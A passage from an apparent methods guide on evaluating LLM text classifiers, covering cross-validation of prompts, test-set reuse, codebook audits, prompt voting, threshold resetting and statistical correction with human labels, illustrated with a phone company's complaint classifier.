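A three-way split works badly with 200 labelled messages, since a 30% share is only 60 messages, about seven of them complaints. Cross-validation uses every message for testing by rotating which ones it holds back.

Social scientists use nested cross-validation to choose among many models and score the choice fairly. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 facts about 15-year-olds and their families from earlier surveys, training up to 15,160 conventional models for each. They divided the families into five outer groups and set one aside at a time. Within the other four, they used five inner groups to find the best way of building a model, then tested it on the group set aside. They also held out half of all the families for a single final run, because their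 own decisions during the study could have overfitted too.

For prompts, the procedure is simpler. With 20 frozen prompts and 200 labelled messages, the company would:

1. Divide the messages into five groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside, find the best prompt on the other 160 messages, and record its accuracy on the 40.
3. Do the same for each group and average the five accuracies.

The inner folds are unnecessary because prompts need no training. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed prompt gives each text the same label in every fold, so nested cross-validation helps less than it does with trained models. Cross-validation still removes the inflation from choosing the best-scoring prompt. It also averages accuracy over 200 messages instead of 60, which reduces the margin of error on an accuracy of 0.90 from about 8 percentage points to about 4.

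The result applies to the procedure of picking the best of these 20 prompts, not to any one prompt. If four different prompts win across the five rounds, the sample is too small to tell the prompts apart.

Five-fold cross-validation only works if the prompts in each round don't depend on the messages held out in that round. An automatic optimiser can start from scratch each time, which takes five times the compute. A person who has read the errors on every message can't forget them, so a team that writes its prompts by hand should keep some messages unread.

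#### SIREN, a method for scoring a shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method for the point at which an optimiser has finished and left several promising prompts. SIREN needs labelled texts that the optimiser never used, and it works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that nobody adds or edits a prompt.
2. Split the texts at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
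3. Score each prompt on the scoring half and convert the scores into weights, so that better prompts count for more.
4. Score the prompts on the held-out half and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different set of texts. The program works out how much each text contributed to the estimate, multiplies the contributions by random numbers, and adds them up. It does this 2,000 times to see how much the estimate varies.

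A text affects the held-out scores in some splits and the weights in others. An ordinary margin of error accounts only for the effect on held-out scores. The bootstrap accounts for both effects without rerunning the optimiser.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They used 11 small open models, two optimisers and four search budgets, which made 176 combinations across the two subjects. Running the whole shortlist on the evaluation texts and reporting the best score gave a result that was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and the optimiser, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points. The best score correctly indicated whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, compared with 167 for SIREN.

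These figures exaggerate SIREN's advantage because the comparison uses SIREN's target, the expected score of someone who picks a prompt from the shortlist at random using the weights. The weights were nearly equal, since a prompt with 90% accuracy had only about 10% more weight than one with 80%. The target was therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt scores above that. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it is meant to estimate, the best score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and each was right about the default prompt in 165 cases. If a team plans to use the best prompt and has about 1,000 test texts, as in the law experiments, reporting that prompt's score adds little error.

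The risk grows with smaller samples and longer shortlists of prompts. In a simulation with 500 texts and 50 equally good prompts, the best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it about 94% of the time.

A simpler check is to pick the winner on half of the texts and rescore it on the other half. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 language-model leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?*. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and a bootstrap correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. A full leaderboard has twice as many tasks as each half, so its error should be smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high and that 13 of the 173 models could plausibly be in the top group.

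They also give a rule for how many texts are needed to keep the winning prompt's test score from overstating its true performance by more than a chosen limit. For 20 equally good prompts, where each pair disagrees on 8% of messages, a limit of one percentage point requires about 1,400 messages.

#### Why a test set wears out

A test score is unbiased only if nobody used the test set to choose or change the prompt. If the company edits its prompt because of a test score, the next score on that set is biased, even if nobody has read the test messages. The test set has become another development set, and the best score on it is inflated in the same way as the best development score.

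*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to make a test set last longer. A program holds the test labels and compares each prompt's development score with its test score. If the two are close, the program returns only the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the test texts. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Checking prompts that don't overfit therefore uses almost none of the budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs new test texts. A small team could get some of the benefit by asking a colleague to hold the labels and reveal only whether the two scores are within 3 points.

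Another approach, the Ladder of Blum and Hardt, publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain why this works and when it fails. Reporting an accurate score for each of *k* submissions, when each may depend on earlier scores, requires a test set that grows in proportion to √*k*. Tracking only the best score so far requires one that grows with log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by ten but only doubles log *k*.

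The advantage disappears when submissions are judged on many criteria. A developer might care about accuracy, cost or performance on one task, and gets new feedback whenever a submission improves on any mixture of these. Allouah and Duchi prove that when the number of criteria is proportional to log *k*, the test set must again be proportional to √*k* in the worst case.

They also tried to exploit this on four public benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their program submitted random rules for choosing between two models, tracked which rules did well on the leaderboard, and combined those by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed every submission that was not worse than an earlier one on all criteria, in 95% of trials the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on separate ones. When it showed only new records on a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

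The program made up to 32,768 submissions and was designed to overfit, unlike ordinary development. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little serious overfitting, and they leave open how often normal development causes it. Still, a classifier team that checks accuracy, precision and recall for each channel after every edit is using many criteria. Agreeing on one metric beforehand and hiding the rest would keep its test set reliable for longer.

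### Equivalent prompts and other examples

A team can find out why a tuned prompt scores well by testing new wordings and new texts together. It writes several paraphrases of the tuned prompt that keep all its rules, then runs the original and the paraphrases on both the development texts and fresh texts. The accuracies below are invented.

| Pattern | Tuned prompt, development texts | Paraphrases, development texts | Tuned prompt, fresh texts | Paraphrases, fresh texts |
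| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucky wording | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Better wording | 94% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Rules that fit only the development texts | 94% | 94% | 90% | 90% |

A lucky wording and a better one get the same scores on the development texts, so only fresh texts can distinguish them. In the last pattern, the paraphrases do as well as the original on the development texts because they share its rules, so rewording a prompt can't reveal a bad rule. Rewording also can't show whether the model uses the written definition. That requires a test like the audit that attached definitions to different labels.

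The same design works for few-shot examples. The team draws several other example sets from the development texts and runs them on the test texts, keeping the instructions unchanged. Li and colleagues showed that a single set can easily look a few points better or worse than it should. If the chosen set scored best on the development texts but ranks in the middle on the test texts, its lead was due to luck.

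New test sets drawn from the same pool can't correct a fault in the pool. If every example comes from an email inbox, the overall score could stay steady across test sets while the classifier keeps missing short complaints sent by chat. Only a test set drawn from chat messages would show the problem.

### Texts from a new source, period or language

Classifiers used in safety testing can transfer badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four existing safety judges with human labels on answers from four language models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 57% and 53%. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between such judges and people. On answers to the same plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, so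 the difference came from how the two models write.

Changing the threshold would not help much. Another of the judges scored a harmful answer above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the kind of request, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers. People labelled only answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which removes the clear refusals that any judge would get right. The labels also can't be used to measure how much harm the judges miss, because nobody checked the answers that the first judge didn't flag. The models and judges are all open and from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a strong current model would judge.

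A score can also change on a new source when the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose a refund offer brings in so many questions in June that complaints fall from 12% of messages to 4%. If the classifier keeps its recall of 0.50 and its false alarm rate of 4.5%, its precision on complaints falls from about 0.60 to 0.32.

| | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | 12% | 4% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
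| False alarm rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Precision | 60% | 31% |

Accuracy rises because most messages are now easy to classify, and precision falls by half because there are fewer complaints to find. Comparing recall and the false alarm rate across periods avoids both misleading effects. If either rate changes, the classifier is labelling similar kinds of message differently, or the messages themselves have changed.

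To check whether the classifier did worse because the new June messages are harder or because the prompt was overfitted, the company can again run its untuned prompt on those messages. It should also have two people independently label some of them. If the two people agree less on the June messages than on the March ones, the classifier's performance may have dropped because the messages are ambiguous or because the codebook doesn't cover refund questions.

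Results in a new language are harder to interpret because the texts usually differ in topic and style as well. Translating the original test texts keeps the content fixed, so a drop in performance points to the language or the translation. Texts originally written in the new language are closer to real use, but a drop on them could have many causes. A project that can test on both should start with the translations, since they can reuse the existing labels.

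### A new model version

Fang and colleagues warn that commercial models can change without notice and that old versions may disappear. They recommend recording the exact model name, the settings, the prompt, the outputs and the time of every call. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers avoid the problem because they can keep the same version indefinitely.

A company that saves its classifier's outputs can easily retest it after an update by rerunning the same prompt on the same messages and counting the changed labels. It then compares that count with how often labels changed when it reran the old version. A 6% change would not be evidence of a difference for a judge as noisy on reruns as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would be clear evidence for one as steady as Claude Haiku 4.5. If more labels have changed than usual, people can label a random sample of the affected messages, as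 in the comparison of two prompts, to find out whether the update made the classifier better or worse.

If accuracy falls after a change of model, the cause may be the prompt rather than the new model, because the prompt was tuned on the old one. A prompt that works well on one model can work poorly on another, as Lu and colleagues found with the order of examples. Running the plain prompt on both models helps separate these explanations. If it does equally well on both and only the tuned prompt does worse on the new one, the company should retune the prompt and then test it on fresh texts, because the old ones influenced the decision to retune.

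*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) tests the same five prompting strategies on two distant model versions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. This design measures how much better models have become at a task. It is less informative about routine updates, which may change many individual labels while barely affecting average accuracy.

### Rerunning the whole procedure

A good test score for one finished prompt doesn't show that the same procedure would produce a good prompt again. Testing this requires repeating the tuning with a new development sample or a new prompt writer, then scoring the new prompt on the same test texts. Optimisers' results can vary a lot between runs, as one optimiser's did on Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay task.

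Zhang and colleagues reran a search over 18 prompt set-ups for law questions, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They drew five development samples of 100 questions and ran the search twice on each, with different random choices. On 200 separate questions, the ten resulting prompts averaged 35.2%. The weighted shortlist from a single run, which they had picked in advance, scored 34.7%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to show that the true gap was under one point.

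Two more searches on each sample narrowed the interval only slightly, to between −2.6 and +1.9. Because there were still only five development samples, the extra runs gave little information about how the result depends on the texts. A team with a fixed budget should therefore use more development samples rather than repeat runs on the same one.

If people write the prompts instead of an optimiser, the company could give two employees the codebook and a different set of 150 messages each, and ask each to write a prompt without seeing the other's. The company then tests both prompts on the same 300 messages. If one scores 90% and the other 84%, the company can't tell whether the writers or the messages caused the difference. Separating the two effects takes at least four people, two for each set of messages, because anyone who has worked on one set will remember it while working on the other.

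Comparing prompts from even two writers is useful because it shows what share of test messages the prompts label differently. Suppose the two prompts disagree on 12% of messages, while paraphrases of either prompt disagree on only 4%. A paraphrase keeps the original writer's reading of the codebook, but a second writer may read it differently. A team that tested only paraphrases would therefore underestimate how much its labels depend on who wrote the prompt.

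## What makes labels more stable, and at what cost?

Clear definitions and examples help most when the prompt leaves a category vague. Voting across several prompts makes labels more stable, but it can't correct a mistake that the prompts share. Resetting the threshold helps when a new prompt or model is stricter or more lenient than the old one, and training a small classifier removes the prompt. None of these methods guarantees a correct rate or comparison. That requires human labels for a random sample of texts, which are usually the most expensive part of the project.

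### Repairing the codebook

When a classifier disagrees with a reference label, rewriting the instructions is only sometimes the right response. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that looks for the cause before anyone edits the codebook:

1. Run the classifier on the development texts and compute precision, recall and F1 for each category. Pick out the category with the lowest F1, if it is clearly worse than the next one, and the category with the largest gap between precision and recall, if that gap is clearly not zero.
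2. Find out which other categories the classifier confuses with these.
3. Read five to ten of the texts behind each confusion and decide what caused it.
4. Rewrite only the entries whose wording caused the errors, one at a time.
5. Score the original codebook and every revision on held-out texts, and make no further edits because of these scores.

The table applies the four causes from Step 3 to the phone company's definition of a complaint, which requires dissatisfaction with a product or service and excludes how-to questions.

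| Message | Classifier | Reference label | Cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You've charged me twice and nobody answers the phone." | Other | Complaint | The model misapplied a clear rule | Improve the prompt or change the model |
| "How do I turn on roaming?" | Other | Complaint | The reference label breaks the rule | Correct the label |
| "I'm still waiting for my SIM card." | Other | Complaint | The rule doesn't say whether mentioning a delay counts as dissatisfaction | Clarify the codebook |
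| "My old provider was dreadful." | Complaint | Other | The codebook never says whose services count | Ask the people who will use the labels to decide |

Tai and Li revise an entry only if the same unclear clause explains most of the texts they read. This guards against adding a new rule for every error, much as TextReg does for automatic optimisers.

Tai and Li tested the audit on two published codebooks, using Llama 3.3 70B as the classifier. The first sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. "Other" was the weakest category, and the classifier labeled 30% of its texts as assassinations. This happened because the codebook mostly defined "other" as events that fit nowhere else, while its entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nobody knew whether the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li wrote two positive conditions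 for "other" and made evidence of targeting a requirement for assassination.

They left another weak category alone. The classifier found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, but near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so no rewording could make a classifier match both.

The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares credit, shifts blame or only describes. One clause put statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something under "descriptive", but another allowed speakers to give credit for future actions. The classifier labelled 70 statements descriptive, and 29 of them belonged in other categories. Under the revised rule, a "must" statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular.

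| Codebook | Category | F1 on held-out texts, original | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Political violence | Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Political violence | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Summit statements | Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Summit statements | Credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| Summit statements | Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 |
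| Summit statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |

The gains for "other", riot and credit-sharing are too large to be due to chance, but the gain for assassination may be due to chance. The blame-shifting scores are based on 21 statements. Average F1 across the 12 types of violence hardly changed, because the revisions affected only a few of them.

Part of the problem with the second codebook was that some of its rules were never written down. The original trained coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A language model, like the independent coders, has only the published text to work from.

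Some codebook revisions help one model but not another. When Tai and Li repeated the tests with Gemma 4 31B, the violence codebook revisions helped it too, raising F1 for "other" by 0.052. The summit codebook revision didn't bring the same gains. A different revision, based on Gemma's own errors, raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. So a team that changes models should test its codebook again.

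The audit takes little human time. With only 20 labelled texts per category, the first two steps picked out the same main problems in at least 96% of 200 random subsamples. The held-out test needs more labelled texts, about 100 per category in these experiments. A higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li didn't have people apply both versions of the codebook, which they say would be a stronger test.

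### Full codebooks or prompting techniques?

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested whether a prompt's detail matters more than its presentation. It used three codebooks from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in players' chat messages, and the other two grade how many steps ahead a player is thinking. The table shows the percentage of texts that the strongest and the smallest of the four models labelled correctly.

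| Model | Task | One-line definitions | Full codebook | Full codebook and examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Promises | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Promises | 64.1 | 63.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Strategic thinking, voting game | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
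| Qwen 3.5 9B | Strategic thinking, coordination games | 38.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 |

Definitions helped a lot with technical concepts but barely helped with promises, which the models already understood in the everyday sense. Examples helped with promises instead. Small models sometimes did best with a shortened description of the experiment.

Presentation mattered much less when the prompt included the full codebook. Changing the layout of the full codebook made a significant difference to GPT-5.4 in one of 12 comparisons and to Qwen 3.5 9B in none. With one-line definitions, half of the layout changes affected Qwen 3.5 9B, some for the better and some for the worse. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering lowered its accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points with only the one-line definitions, but made no clear difference with the full codebook.

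Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that prompt sensitivity is probably an artefact of vague prompts and small models, which extends Pecher and colleagues' finding about fuller instructions. Their design supports this for accuracy but provides less evidence about individual labels. They compared prompts with McNemar's test, which would find no significant difference between prompts A and B from the first section, even though the two disagree on 80 messages. They also kept only texts on which both human annotators agreed, which excludes the ambiguous texts whose labels flip most easily.

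They also suggest that a prompt is well specified if rewording it doesn't change the results. Stable results are a useful hint, but the safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested were stable under rewording partly because the written policy had little effect on their judgments.

### Voting across prompts

Voting runs several equivalent prompts on each text and keeps the majority label. Liu tested panels of one, three, five and ten prompts on the question-sorting task. With GPT-4o mini, labels from single prompts matched on 71% of questions on average, those from panels of five on nearly 90%, and those from panels of ten on about 95%. The standard deviation of the agreement rates fell by about 90%. Accuracy rose by about 9%, and the cost rose tenfold.

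The agreement figure is somewhat inflated because Liu had only 20 prompts, so two panels of ten drawn at random would share five of them on average. The accuracy gain is relative to an average prompt, which scored 71.8%, so the vote scored roughly 78–81%. That is close to the 80.8% of the best single prompt, and voting doesn't require the labelled texts needed to find that prompt.

Voting removes errors that the prompts make on different texts. Prompts A and B missed the same complaints but raised different false alarms. If a third prompt, M, also missed those complaints and raised another 40 false alarms that neither A nor B raised, a majority vote of the three would remove all the false alarms but still miss the complaints.

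| | Complaints caught | Complaints missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one prompt | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90% |
| Majority of A, B and M | 60 | 60 | 0 | 94% |

Each of the 120 false alarms gets only one vote out of three, so majority voting removes them all. If they fell at random among the 880 ordinary messages, about five would get a second vote and remain. The company would still miss the same 60 complaints however many prompts of this kind it added. A second panel that made the same mistake would miss them too, so high agreement between panels wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce a consistent mistake.

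Using different models for the votes may not help much, because different LLMs often make highly correlated errors (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026).

A team can make fewer model calls by running three prompts first and the other seven only when those three disagree. If the first three agree on 85% of texts, the average is about four calls per text instead of ten. Some labels will differ from those of the full panel, because the other seven prompts would sometimes have outvoted the first three.

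### Resetting the decision threshold

If a new prompt or model version makes a classifier stricter but ranks the texts in the same order, moving the threshold restores the old labels exactly. Suppose a model update lowers every score under prompt A, so that the classifier catches 43 complaints instead of 60 and wrongly flags 18 ordinary messages instead of 40. Lowering the threshold until it flags 100 messages again brings back the same labels, including the old mistakes. This requires a saved set of messages but no human labels.

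Choosing the best threshold for a purpose requires labelled texts. The company scores the texts and picks the threshold that meets its target, such as catching 80% of complaints. The table shows how prompt A's classifier could perform if its scores follow the signal detection model described earlier.

| Threshold | Complaints caught | Ordinary messages flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
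| High | 60 of 120 | 40 of 880 | 60% |
| Medium | 76 | 79 | 49% |
| Low | 96 | 175 | 35% |

The classifier tells the messages apart equally well in all three rows. Which row is best depends on whether missing a complaint costs the company more than reading a false alarm. Contextual calibration also moves the threshold and needs no labels, but it doesn't account for these costs.

A threshold set on few complaints is imprecise. If the company has 50 labelled complaints and picks the score that 40 of them exceed, the true recall could be about 11 points above or below 80%. The company then has to measure the result on other texts, because it chose the threshold to fit these 50.

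Like contextual calibration, the method needs a score for every text. Asking the model to write a confidence number is a weak substitute, because models tend to repeat a few round values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Adjusting the threshold also can't reconcile prompts that rank the messages differently, as J and L do.

### Training a small classifier instead

A small language model fine-tuned to predict the labels directly has no instructions to reword and is cheap to run on millions of texts.

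With enough labelled data, a trained classifier can also be more accurate than a prompted LLM. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco compared their few-shot prompts for toxic posts with published classifiers trained on the same datasets. On a sexism dataset with 14,000 training posts, their best prompt had a macro-F1 of 0.752, which was 0.122 below the best trained system. On tweets about Brexit, with 784 training tweets, the best prompt scored 0.915 and the best trained system 0.932, a difference of about three tweets in a test set of 168. On hate speech from the social network Gab, the best prompt beat the dataset's original classifier by 0.08 in F1 for hateful posts.

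These comparisons favour the prompts, because each prompting score is the best of 42 combinations of model and prompt on the test set. The trained systems' true lead on sexism is therefore probably a little larger.

The main drawback of training a classifier is the labelling. At 30 seconds per text, one person would need about 117 hours to label 14,000 posts once. A trained classifier is also harder to update when definitions change. When the company stops counting late SIM cards as complaints, it can change a sentence in a prompt, but a trained classifier needs relabelled examples. Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuned models kept following the original labelling scheme even when the prompt contained a different codebook. Training also doesn't remove all instability, since a different training sample would give a somewhat different classifier.

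Training therefore suits a project with thousands of labelled texts, a settled definition and a large volume to label. The phone company has 120 labelled complaints and a definition that keeps changing, so a prompt is the better choice for now.

### Correcting estimates with human labels

Researchers who want a rate or a comparison don't need every label to be right. They can label a random sample by hand, measure the classifier's errors on it, and remove the effect of those errors from the final estimate. Two methods do this, prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL). In their simplest form, both replace the label of each text that people have checked with:

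corrected label = *g* + (*y* − *g*) / π

Here *g* is the classifier's label (1 for a complaint, 0 otherwise), *y* is the human label, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for checking. Unchecked texts keep the label *g*.

Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages as complaints, and people check a random 500, so the chance of a message being checked, π, is 0.05. In the checked sample, a missed complaint gets the label 0 + 1 / 0.05 = 20, because it stands for about 20 missed complaints in the whole set. A false alarm's label changes from 1 to 1 − 1 / 0.05 = −19. If people find 31 missed complaints and 21 false alarms, the corrected total is 1,000 + 620 − 420 = 1,200, or 12% of messages. PPI averages the corrected labels, and DSL uses them in a regression.

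The correction would fix the error from prompt G, which reversed the difference between emails and chats. Suppose there are 5,000 emails and 5,000 chats, with complaint rates of 14% and 10%, and people check 250 of each. The table shows the average result each method would give.

| Labels used | Email rate minus chat rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt G, all 10,000 messages | −3.4 points | 0.5 |
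| People, 500 messages | +4.0 | 2.9 |
| Prompt G, corrected with the 500 | +4.0 | 1.9 |

Prompt G's own labels give a precise estimate with the wrong sign. The human labels alone are right on average, but a study of this size would find a significant difference only 28% of the time. Correction raises that to only 54%.

#### How much the classifier adds

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R². For a complaint rate, R² is the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones. For prompt A, R² is 0.24, so 760 human labels would be as good as 1,000 without the classifier. A classifier that caught 95% of complaints and flagged 1% of other messages would have an R² of 0.87, and 130 human labels would be enough.

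If the classifier is poor, the simple formula can be worse than using the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies *g* by a weight that shrinks when the classifier is unreliable. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. Still, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement on judgments of which of two answers people preferred, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the top label, can also make the corrected estimate more efficient.

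Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested DSL on published political science data in which LLM labels had reversed the sign of an estimate. For every model, the correction brought the estimates back in line with those from human labels. But people had to label about half the texts before the confidence intervals came close to those from the full human-labelled data.

Other tests suggest that these methods help prevent false findings, which is their main purpose. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that tests corrected with PPI kept the false positive rate at its intended level on real data from LLM judges. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports a follow-up study in which DSL used only 25 human labels per task. DSL's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 tasks, which is good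 for so few labels but below the usual 95%.

#### Do corrections beat human labels alone?

The replication project that tested 2,361 hypotheses also compared 21 ways of using human labels. Mixing some human labels with uncorrected LLM labels produced false positives for 30–38% of hypotheses where there was no difference, instead of the intended 5%. Confidence-driven inference, a relative of PPI in which people label the texts the model is likely to get wrong, reduced the false positive rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. DSL also reduced it.

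The corrected methods missed or reversed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. On average, the most effective remedy was to discard the LLM labels and analyse 1,000 human labels alone. This gave about a 20% overall risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 31–50% for LLM labels without any remedy. Labels from strong LLMs lowered the risk only when there were very few human labels.

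The comparison with the uncorrected mixture is a little unfair to the corrections. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of LLM labels as true, so it finds more differences, both real and false. The comparison with human labels alone is harder to dismiss. The blog post *Language Model Hacking* calls the result surprising, because in theory a corrected estimate should usually beat one from the same human labels alone, and suggests that a few unusual cases may have distorted the average. It also cites a second large study, which found that DSL became worthwhile only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels.

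Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) introduced confidence-driven inference in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* and described its conclusions as valid and no less accurate than those from human labels alone. The paper predates the replication project's test, so it isn't a response to it.

Dataset size may explain part of the conflict. Many of the project's tasks had only a few thousand texts, and the project included a task at a given budget as long as human labels covered no more than 70% of the task's texts. When people have labelled 1,000 of 2,000 texts, the classifier can add information about only the other 1,000. A company with 100,000 unlabelled messages and an accurate classifier has much more to gain. The choice of method matters too. *LUCID* (2026) cites a comparison across 16 dataset-model pairs in which DSL had a lower error than PPI when human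 labels were few.

#### Which texts people should label

A random sample is inefficient when the category is rare, because it contains few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example from job postings. About 13% of postings had the feature of interest and the classifier missed 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings contained only about 18 misses. The misses caused all of the bias in that study. A researcher can over-sample likely misses if every text has a known, non-zero chance of selection, π, because dividing by π then gives the over-sampled texts less weight.

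One shortcut is to measure the classifier's overall recall and false alarm rate and use them to adjust every result. This fails when the error rates differ between the groups being compared, as they do with prompt G. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how toxicity spreads in online conversations, found that such an adjustment didn't correct the bias because the errors depended on a comment's position in the conversation. It recommends reporting the estimate from human labels, with an interval.

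Researchers who use ordinary confidence intervals also shouldn't keep adding human labels until the result becomes significant, because repeated checking makes false positives more likely. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* offers intervals designed to stay valid however often researchers check the results.

### Fixing and recording the choices

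The easiest way to avoid choosing a labelling pipeline because it gives a convenient result is to settle the pipeline before seeing any results. A written plan, registered publicly if the work is for publication, should fix the codebook, the prompt and its examples, the exact model version, the threshold, the rule for unreadable answers, and how the team will choose and use human labels. The report must then include any later change and the reason for it.

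The plan should also require a list of every prompt and model tried, so readers can judge how much the winner's score may be inflated.

Registration stops the company from trying E, F and G and then publishing the one it likes, but it doesn't make the labels correct, since the company might register prompt G. Registering several prompts and reporting all of them is more informative. With the results of all three, a reader would know that the direction of the difference depended on the prompt.

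The replication project favours a larger version of this, multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the result for every reasonable combination of model and prompt. *Language Model Hacking* questions this approach because it is hard to say which combinations are reasonable, and running them all may be very expensive. A short list of prompts fixed in advance avoids both problems, but it shows only how much the result varies across those prompts.
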